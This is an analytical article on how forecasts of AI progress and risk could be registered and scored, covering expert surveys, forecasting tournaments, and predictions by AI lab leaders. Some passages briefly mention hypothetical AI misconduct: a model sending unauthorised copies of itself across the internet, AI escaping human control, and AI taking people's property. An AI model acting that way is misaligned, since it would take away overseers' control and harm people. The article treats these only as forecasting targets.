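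The institute had a reasonable case for the design. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could objectively score a direct question. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that asking about the panel separates an expert's personal stubbornness from the group's judgment. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his peers will say, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. A commenter added that asking about other people can reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal largely accepted this point, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the question at issue was the one many readers would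 quote.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But the original version had already spread, and in December 2025, after the correction, the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the result as "only a 23% chance". A simple but wrong claim is easier to repeat than one about how a panel will vote, so a registry that changes a question to make it scoreable should expect others to report the results as answers to the original question.

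titotal's remedy was to ask several questions. Experts would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each would be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that would agree if a given scenario really happened. The first question captures what experts believe, and titotal thinks the institute could score the other two.

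That seems right about the panel's most common answer. The question about agreement is harder to score, because someone would have to decide whether progress had been rapid, which is the dispute the institute was trying to avoid. But even if the answers weren't scored, readers could use the sums above to check whether an expert's answers were consistent. The institute's defence explains why it wanted a scoreable question, but gives little reason to leave out the direct one. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later wave of the survey, in which the institute asked panellists when they expected a "rapid AI progress" scenario. That sounds closer to what readers wanted to know.

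Other projects have also proposed human judges for questions that no dataset can settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, often relies on a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate of, for example, the share of US patents for designs generated mainly by AI. This could work well when the council only has to estimate a quantity, but when it has to judge something like how dangerous a model is, forecasters will again have to predict the judges' opinions as well as what happens.

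### When the scoreable questions say little about the risk

On the same list, a question's importance is only loosely connected to how easily it can be scored. The question rated most important is about how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power was to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, and the list marks it as possibly unresolvable. The lowest rating went to a question that is much easier to check, about the year in which a language model would first be able to take in a million words at once.

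Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can get quick, objective feedback on short-run questions, but those questions may have little to do with human extinction. Questions about extinction are relevant, but they may take decades to resolve, and by then the answers may be useless. They recommend using both kinds of question.

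The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022, had such a mixture. Its 172 questions ranged from test scores to human extinction, and by mid-2025 only 38 had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

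| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that the experts are also the better guide to AI risk, because there are only four results, and they probably all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than most people expected. Someone could have foreseen that without any special insight into whether a very capable AI would turn on people.

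Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' disadvantage on AI didn't make them less accurate overall because the other questions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and green technology. For example, both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, and the experts' median was further from the actual cost. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

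The most important result for a registry is that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. People who thought AI might well destroy humanity were about as accurate at short-run forecasting as people who thought the danger was tiny. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would therefore barely change a policymaker's estimate of the risk.

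A good short-run record may still be useful evidence about extinction. With 38 questions on very different subjects, luck could hide real differences in skill, and questions mostly about AI might distinguish better between forecasters. But the tournament's rules, which seem to have worked as intended, haven't yet helped to settle the disagreement that matters most. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the answer depends on one person's judgment.

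Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested a way to get feedback sooner. In their "reciprocal scoring", the organisers split very accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. The teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other, even if the question is about 2050. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to think hard about the truth, their best strategy should be to do the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier work in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts over short periods.

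They also admit that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. In the tournament, for example, a team of superforecasters trying to predict another such team's estimate of the chance that AI would win gold at a mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would probably have done well by saying about 2%. They would have received an excellent score within the week, but AI systems won gold three years later.

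Another response is to look for short-run questions that bear on the long-run risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000. They asked each person which earlier events would change their estimate, and by how much. A chain of such events, with a probability at each step, is a conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view of the risk.

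A question is informative in this sense if the event has a real chance of happening and would change people's minds. An event that would make extinction seem almost certain is of little use as an indicator if it almost certainly won't happen. Most questions resolve surprisingly little. Imagine someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely and sees a 10% chance of a warning sign that would raise this to 20%. If the sign never appears, her estimate falls to about 3.3%. Using the Brier score, her expected uncertainty about extinction is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 now. Once she knows whether the sign appeared, it will be

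0.1 × (0.2 × 0.8) + 0.9 × (0.033 × 0.967) ≈ 0.045.

So even a sign that would quadruple her estimate removes only about 5% of the uncertainty on average.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

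These ratios are large, but the numbers behind them are small. The best platform question would resolve 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would resolve 6.34%, and it runs until 2050. The best question for 2030 would resolve 3.55%. It asked about AI systems taking away people's rights or property on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. An eleven-month freeze would not meet that condition, so this method also has to give up some relevance to get a clear test.

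The sample was very small, and the raters made some of their forecasts in under a minute. They were also mostly sceptical about the risk, while most of the experts interviewed were worried about it. The two groups may disagree about what would count as evidence, since the superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts tended to prefer questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions. A registry that used only one group's favourite questions might fail to persuade the other. The study also measured how far people expected to change their minds, and they might not actually do so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

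## Who takes part, and who stays away?

Well-written questions are of limited use if the people whose claims matter most won't answer them. Famous commentators have good reasons to refuse, as the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). A pundit who does badly in a public forecasting contest loses reputation. One who does fairly well may too, because the contest will probably show that she is little better than her readers and worse than a formula that extends current trends. She keeps her reputation only if she is as good as her fans imagine. Gardner and Tetlock thought it was sensible for her to keep offering opinions that imply deep insight but "never get pinned down".

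Some invented numbers show how lopsided the choice can be. Suppose a famous AI researcher has a 40% chance of a good score. A good score would bring her $10,000 worth of extra attention, a bad one would cost her $50,000, and her time is worth $5,000. Joining is then worth

0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $50,000 − $5,000 = −$31,000.

Declining costs her perhaps $1,000, since few people will notice. She would need at least a 90% chance of a good score for joining to make sense. A junior researcher might have the same 40% chance of a good score, but gain $20,000 from a good score and lose $2,000 from a bad one. Joining would be worth $1,800 to him, and a 32% chance of a good score would be enough to justify it.

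| Forecaster and terms | Value of joining | Value of declining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, under his own name | $1,800 | $0 | Joins |
| Famous, under her own name | −$31,000 | −$1,000 | Declines |
| Famous, anonymous | −$5,000 | −$1,000 | Declines |
| Famous, anonymous, paid $6,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | Joins |
| Famous, under her own name, loses a $40,000 contract if she declines | −$31,000 | −$41,000 | Joins |

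A registry would have to pay the famous researcher more than $30,000 to take part under her own name, but only a little over $4,000 if it kept her anonymous. Anonymity makes recruiting her cheaper, but it prevents readers from finding out whether she in particular is worth listening to. Requiring her to take part avoids the payment, though she may comply as vaguely as the rules allow. The junior researcher's willingness to join isn't evidence that he knows more, since the two were equally likely to do well.

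Some commentators have less to lose from a wrong forecast. A discussion of forecasting on Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, gave the example of Dick Morris, a Fox News commentator who predicted a surge for Mitt Romney that never came. Morris later explained that he had known Romney was losing but wanted to encourage his own side. Partisan audiences tend to forgive such misses. The same may be true of audiences devoted to someone for their views on AI, but a person who loses nothing by being wrong has little reason to forecast carefully.

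### What it took to recruit experts

Tetlock had met this reluctance in his early research on political judgment, published as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and the stability of states. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recall that he had to promise anonymity to get "wary professionals" to cooperate. Readers learned that people who relied on one big idea predicted worse than people who drew on many, but not which experts had done well or badly. The economist Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), expected most academics to demand a high price for being scored in public, and saw little interest among funders in paying it.

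The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required far more time than an ordinary survey. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who worked the minimum hours and received $2,000 would earn roughly $42 to $56 an hour. The notice also appealed to people's sense of mission and promised training in forecasting.

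Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers chose 80 experts. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant stayed because of the money, a sense of commitment and a belief that the world needs more forecasting. Another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected: a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and feedback from teammates often took more than a week. That participant's team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and the anonymity may have made it easier both to join and to drop out.

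The reader who raised the drop-out rates suggested that months of forecasting, a familiar hobby for superforecasters, is a strange thing for an expert to agree to, so the experts who took part might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, in which worry about AI is common. If the reader is right, part of the gap between the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 (6%) and the superforecasters' (1%) comes from who signed up. The reader suggested testing this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields, who would find the tournament just as odd.

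LEAP, the institute's later panel, made taking part much easier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts receive $2,000 a year for 12 surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the base payment comes to about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much and spend about twice as long. The published findings are mostly about groups, so an expert can do badly without public embarrassment.

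Even on these terms, most of the people the institute wanted did not take part. Of the 1,640 people in the AI industry on its list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 11% of the policy specialists and about 7% of the whole list. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% after the first one, then by 4% after the second. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, broadly defined, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who responded.

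The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring, but the method assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think much like those who didn't. If the employees who know the most alarming information are also the most reluctant to write down a number, reweighting can't recover their views. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect.

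Experts may be more willing to answer a survey that isn't a contest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts in three rounds on how severe various harms from AI would be. Of the 826 people its organisers invited through channels they could track, 20% completed it, and 79% of all 272 participants finished every round. Comparing this survey with LEAP doesn't show that scoring drives experts away, because LEAP's organisers sought particularly prominent people and wanted a commitment lasting years.

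AI Digest did not recruit specific people for its 2025 survey, and Epoch AI reports that most of the forecasters came through posts on X and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

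This group's youth fits the example of the junior researcher, though an AI newsletter would attract young people anyway. Some established forecasters also took part under their own names, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third. People who expected these machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey's slant may not have much harmed its short-run forecasts. Reading the median as the field's opinion would still be a mistake.

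The kinds of expertise a registry loses also matter. Karger and colleagues expect generalists with strong records to forecast better than specialists, but they suspect that specialists are better at identifying the early events that would signal a danger. If a registry attracted only keen forecasters, they might score well on questions that a specialist would never have chosen. Karger and colleagues propose comparing teams picked mainly for accuracy with teams picked mainly for variety of views.

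Their ideal recruit is intensely committed to preserving life and to accuracy. Since few people fit that description, they want to test different combinations of money and recognition, including titles such as "super-question-generators". Titles seem more likely to attract people who are not yet well known, since a professor whom journalists already call every week gains little from one.

### When researchers had to register

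Medical researchers had little reason to register their trials voluntarily, but many leading journals began to require it in 2005. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked on the US government's registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May of that year and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. The journals had less success in getting registrants to be specific. Companies left the main outcome field blank for about a quarter of the trials they registered in those months.

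AI risk claims have no gatekeeper comparable to medical journals. Medical researchers need to publish in journals, and so many leading ones required trial registration that it was hard to go elsewhere. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe on a podcast needs only a willing host, and a host who insisted on registered probabilities would lose guests to other shows. AI companies can publish predictions on their own websites. Funders could make forecasting a condition of their grants, and governments could require AI laboratories to publish risk estimates, but neither would affect most commentators.

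### Grading people who never agreed to it

An archive can include people who would never join a tournament, because they have already made their claims in public. A 2026 proposal on LessWrong describes such an archive for AI, a website where readers could look up any influential person's whole record. The site would combine forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment with predictions from interviews, posts and podcasts. Anyone could submit a prediction, and moderators would check it before adding it. The site would prioritize the most important claims by the most important people.

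The author mainly argues that people currently benefit from being vague, because someone who gives a date and a probability can be proved wrong, while someone who says that AI "could soon become dangerous" can't. The author therefore proposes grading vague claims too. Graders would either settle on a precise meaning or judge informally whether the person seems to have been right, and they would flag their uncertainty.

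Vague claims might still have an advantage. A generous grader will find something that matches "could soon become dangerous", and the speaker will get credit for a prediction that had little chance of failing. A strict grader will have to invent a deadline that the speaker never accepted. It might work better to mark such claims "too vague to grade" and show what share of each person's claims get that label. Readers could then see, for example, that a commentator with three correct predictions had also made 40 that nobody could check.

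The proposal names two dangers. The first is that people will defer to whoever has the best record. If one forecaster scores well and ten others copy her estimate, readers will see 11 people agreeing when only one of them has looked at the evidence. The author would therefore like the site to include only "inside views", meaning what people conclude on their own before adjusting for what others think. But a proper scoring function rewards a forecaster's best overall estimate, and for most people that includes some deference to better forecasters. A site that scored inside views would ask people for numbers they don't fully believe. It would also be hard to tell which kind of view someone gave in an interview.

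The second danger is that someone will build up a good record and then use it to make one misleading claim credible at a critical moment. An average score gives little protection against this. Suppose a forecaster has made 50 predictions with an average Brier score of 0.05, then gives a disaster a 1% chance when she privately thinks it likely. If the disaster happens, her average rises only to about 0.07. The author thinks the risk is manageable as long as readers don't put all their trust in a few people. A registry could also give more weight to important questions, but it would have to identify them before anyone knew how they turned out.

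The idea of tracking people without their consent is much older than this proposal. Gardner and Tetlock wanted a *Consumer Reports* for punditry, modelled on the American magazine that tests products, but worried about finding sponsors, and about finding pundits who would make testable claims. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, graded more than 6,000 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts between 2005 and 2012, and judged about 47% of them accurate. Stock prices made the forecasts unusually easy to grade. Ordinary predictions take more work, as Kurzweil's did, and nobody was responsible for keeping his record up to date. The LessWrong author had tried to build the new site with an AI coding tool, found it too much for one sitting, and was looking for someone to help over a weekend.

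### Vaguer, quieter or more careful?

People who learn that an archive is grading them might replace "will" with "70% likely", which would be an improvement, or with "could", which would make their claims useless for grading. They might also stop making predictions, and the public could lose a warning from someone who knew about a real danger. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people on both sides of a heated debate would make more cautious claims once they competed in tournaments. They had not tested this, and their suspicion concerns people who have agreed to be scored and know the rules.

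Nobody seems to have measured how AI commentators respond when an archive grades them without their consent. Unknown rules could encourage vaguer claims, since a speaker who can't tell how a grader will read a claim is safest making one that fits almost any outcome. But known rules can help people avoid being graded, since anyone who knows that the archive skips undated claims can leave out the date.

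An experiment could separate these effects by dividing a few hundred commentators at random into three groups. Researchers would tell the first group nothing, tell the second that an archive will grade their public predictions, and give the third the same warning along with the grading rules. After a year, raters who didn't know which group each person was in would count the predictions and note how many had a date, a checkable event and a probability. If the second group became vaguer and the third didn't, archives would have a good reason to publish their rules before they start collecting.

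## Which predictions by AI labs and researchers can be scored?

Many of the best-known claims about AI come from people who run AI companies, and they rarely consider how their claims would be scored. One example is Amodei's prediction about AI-written code. It bears on risk because AI that can write most of an AI company's code is a step towards AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

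### Amodei's 90%

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025, in a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

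The second claim is hedged with "may", so almost no outcome could prove it wrong, though people often repeat it as a firm prediction. The first has a number and a deadline, 10 September 2025, but is still hard to grade because "the code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests Anthropic's, but the surrounding discussion was about jobs in general. It is also unclear whether "writing" code includes the many short scripts that programmers run once and throw away.

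In autumn 2025, The Information took the broad reading and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took what its author considered the charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic alone. It still judged the prediction false about seven months after he made it, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that this reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing more routine work.

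Amodei disagreed. In an interview that Redwood Research quotes, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had predicted 90% of the *lines* of code, and that this had happened "at least at some places". That supports the commenter who told jessicata that he had probably meant lines, but "at least at some places" is a much weaker claim than the original prediction.

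The published figures vary with what people count:

| What counts as code | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All code (Claude's estimate for The Information) | Autumn 2025 | About 40% |
| All code that reaches production (same estimate) | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase (Redwood Research's estimate) | Autumn 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic's code, including one-off scripts (Redwood Research's estimate) | Autumn 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50% |
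| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase (Anthropic's figure) | May 2026 | Over 80% |

Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic was still reporting only "more than 80%". It says its leaders' higher estimates include scripts and experimental code. It also calls its own figure conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining code wasn't typed by humans either. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool informally put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).

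Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was the last outside grade and the most favorable. The blogger had put the prediction on a calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. By March 2026, the blogger thought AI might well be writing 90% of all code that day, and that Amodei's main mistake was making the change sound too simple, since much of the AI's code was for programs nobody would otherwise have written. This is a fair assessment of Amodei's general view, but it relies on code written six months after September 2025, the date the prediction was about.

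Redwood Research also estimated how wrong the prediction was. If Amodei's median was about four and a half months, he might have given AI a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. The post's author had expected a miss and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei. One bit means having given twice the probability to what happened, so on the yes-or-no question the author would have needed to give a miss slightly more than 70%. The credit is modest, and it depends on probabilities that neither of them had stated beforehand.

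A registry that fixed its scoring rules first could have asked whether AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic in the second week of September 2025. By Redwood Research's estimate, the answer was clearly No. Amodei might have refused to answer such a narrow question, or given it a much lower probability. An archive that collected claims first would have kept his wording, including the "may", but its grader would have had to choose a row of the table after seeing the numbers.

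### Altman's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him warning, "We may totally fail at this goal". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he said "we think it is plausible" in the accompanying livestream.

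A reporter for The Information heard OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describe the same goal and called it a "very specific prediction". But people can sensibly set goals that they expect to miss, so a grader can't tell from a goal how likely the speaker thought success was. If OpenAI met the goal, reading "plausible" as 30% would give Altman a poor Brier score of 0.49, while reading it as 70% would give him 0.09. OpenAI could also work towards the goal, so success would be evidence of engineering ability at least as much as of foresight. A registry could reasonably record whether companies meet their goals, but it should keep those results out of forecasting scores.

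OpenAI has made claims that are closer to predictions. For example, it said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. The claim has a date, but almost anything could count as a very small discovery.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

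The objection is right about who did the grading, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have invented the whole definition at the end. A summary of Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the intern in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. That was five months after Altman's announcement and six before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki had described a different system in October 2025, one that could significantly accelerate researchers' work by using massive amounts of computing power. A system could meet either description without meeting the other.

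The definition also doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both figures are consistent with the announcement, since an intern working "under human direction" can need help. But a grader who expected an intern to finish most multi-day tasks reliably would want better evidence. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

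Other tests of "intern" were available. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Traders on Manifold's *AI for AI 1* forecast when someone would be able to use a model "instead of hiring an intern" for machine-learning engineering, and put 75% on this happening before 2026. The question's author listed the expected abilities in advance, such as turning a paper into a rough working program and graphing the results. The author warned that the question would resolve "somewhat subjectively", but forecasters could at least tell from the list that the model's program could contain bugs.

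Altman said OpenAI's 2028 goal was to build a true automated researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Unless someone else defines the term, OpenAI will probably judge whether it has met that goal too.

### When a percentage isn't one person's probability

Forecasters outside the companies are more likely to give numbers, but these can also be hard to score. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A grader would first have to decide how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. Even with that settled, the Brier score depends on what the range means:

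| How the grader treats 35–65% | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast at the midpoint, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One author's forecast of 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Another author's forecast of 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| The average of those two authors' scores | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Whichever end turns out closer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The midpoint treats the group as having no view either way. It also scores slightly better than the average of the two authors, and this is true of any group whose members disagree. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ with mean m,

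average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)².

The last term measures how much the members disagree (here it is 0.15², or about 0.02), so a group whose members disagree can always improve its apparent score by merging their forecasts before scoring. Merging is sensible if readers want the group's best estimate, but it hides which members were right. The rule in the last row of the table is too generous because it rewards a group for giving a wider range, and a range of "0–100%" would earn a perfect score. A registry that fixes its scoring rules first avoids both problems by asking each author for one number.

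A registry would also need a rule for forecasts that change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to nearly 30%, and describes these guesses as "reflectively unstable". If that automation happens by then, the earlier forecast gets a Brier score of 0.72 and the later one about 0.49, where lower is better, so a registry that keeps only one of them partly determines the forecaster's score by which one it keeps.

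*The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic's October 2026 survey, found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. These figures are shares of people, so a grader who treated 91% as a probability would repeat the mistake of the readers who misread the 23% in the LEAP survey. Suppose "expect" means thinking something more than 50% likely. If the 91% all put the probability just over 50% and the other respondents put it at zero, the average would be about 46%. If the 91% were certain and the others put it just under 50%, the average would be about 95%. A Brier score for Anthropic's staff could therefore vary widely depending on which probability the grader assumed.

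A grader could instead mark each respondent right or wrong in 2030, which would show whether staff or the public were right more often. But "capable of" doesn't require AI to have made such a discovery, and Nobel committees often take decades to recognise one. Someone would have to decide what counts as a Nobel-level discovery without relying on a prize.

### Cotra's registered forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were much easier to score because she answered AI Digest's fixed questions. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the question on AI companies' revenue. She predicted about $17 billion, and the result was roughly $30.5 billion.

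The question asked Cotra to forecast December's revenue multiplied by 12, but she had misread it as asking for the whole year's revenue, which turned out to be very close to her forecast of $17 billion. Had she been grading a loosely worded prediction of her own, she could have said she meant the whole year's revenue. But she noticed that she must have reached her number by multiplying the baseline she was given, which was also a December figure multiplied by 12, so she counted the forecast as a miss. The question's fixed wording made the generous reading harder to defend, though her honesty mattered too.

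For 2026 she set her own questions, some of which are easier for others to grade than others. Her revenue forecast is clear to a grader because she specifies a median of $110 billion, a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, each with about 80% confidence. Grading some of these depends on her taste, such as whether AI can write a text adventure that she considers as good as a particular favourite. For tasks that are expensive to test, she will rely on friends who understand AI well.

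Her more extreme milestones are even harder to score. She gave a 10% chance to the nearly full automation of AI research, which she defines as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The AI Futures Project similarly defines its automated coder as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Both definitions are clearer than "AI does most of the research", but no company is likely to run either experiment, so a grader would have to estimate the result, probably with help from people inside the company.

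Cotra also gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would irrecoverably escape human control by the end of 2026. She said she recorded this estimate because some people act as if anyone worried about AI must be predicting disaster within minutes. If an archive stored only "Cotra warns of loss of control", a scorer could later mark her wrong because no such escape had happened, even though she had considered that outcome 99.5% likely.

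### Companies that forecast and rate their own models

In its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Union asks AI companies to forecast risks from their models. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter commit to sorting risks into tiers and estimating when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

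These estimates could be very useful to a registry, since they come from people who know what the companies are building. But the companies send them to the EU's AI Office as part of a longer safety document, and they have to publish only a summary of it, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code doesn't require anyone to score the estimates once the dates have passed. Each company also defines its own tiers and tests its own models, so it can affect the forecast, the event and the evidence of whether the event happened.

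AI companies' safety frameworks mostly describe what the companies will do once a model reaches a dangerous level, without predicting when that will happen. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for "informal forecasts" of whether further training would improve a model's results before the next round of tests, but these are not public estimates.

Lab leaders sometimes supply the missing dates in interviews. In the interview where he made his prediction about code, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 in 2025. He described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person do things that would otherwise take, for example, a PhD in virology. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards two months after the interview. The claim looks correct if it is scored by the adoption of those safeguards, but the result is less clear if it is scored by the models' abilities, because Anthropic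 acted partly as a precaution.

A company has a conflict of interest whenever its own rating decides whether a prediction came true, but the direction of the bias is hard to predict. A high rating can disrupt a company's work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, and it restricted work on the model. The computing power used to train Astra-class models by trial and error fell by 59% in the following week. Such restrictions give a company a reason to avoid a high rating, although OpenAI moved most of the computing power to other models, so the disruption was smaller than the drop suggests. But investors can also take a high rating as a sign that a model is powerful, and a cautious company may adopt one early to be safe. A registry therefore can't assume that companies understate danger and adjust for it.

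The conflict remains even when the rules are careful. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about one of OpenAI's own tests of AI research ability. Under its rules, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the tasks, and the question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. That is better than having no plan, as happened when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. But OpenAI can still void the question by publishing nothing, and it will know the score when it decides whether to publish.

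### Conditional warnings

Many warnings about AI depend on what people do in response. In the same interview, Amodei said that if companies did nothing about the risks of ASL-3 models, the number of people able to carry out highly destructive acts could rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. Anthropic did add safeguards, so his condition was not met and nobody can check his numbers.

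Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, shows how precise a conditional forecast has to be. His example specifies five things:

- the condition, which is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards
- the outcome, an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people
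- the deadline, 1 June 2029
- the place, which is anywhere in the world
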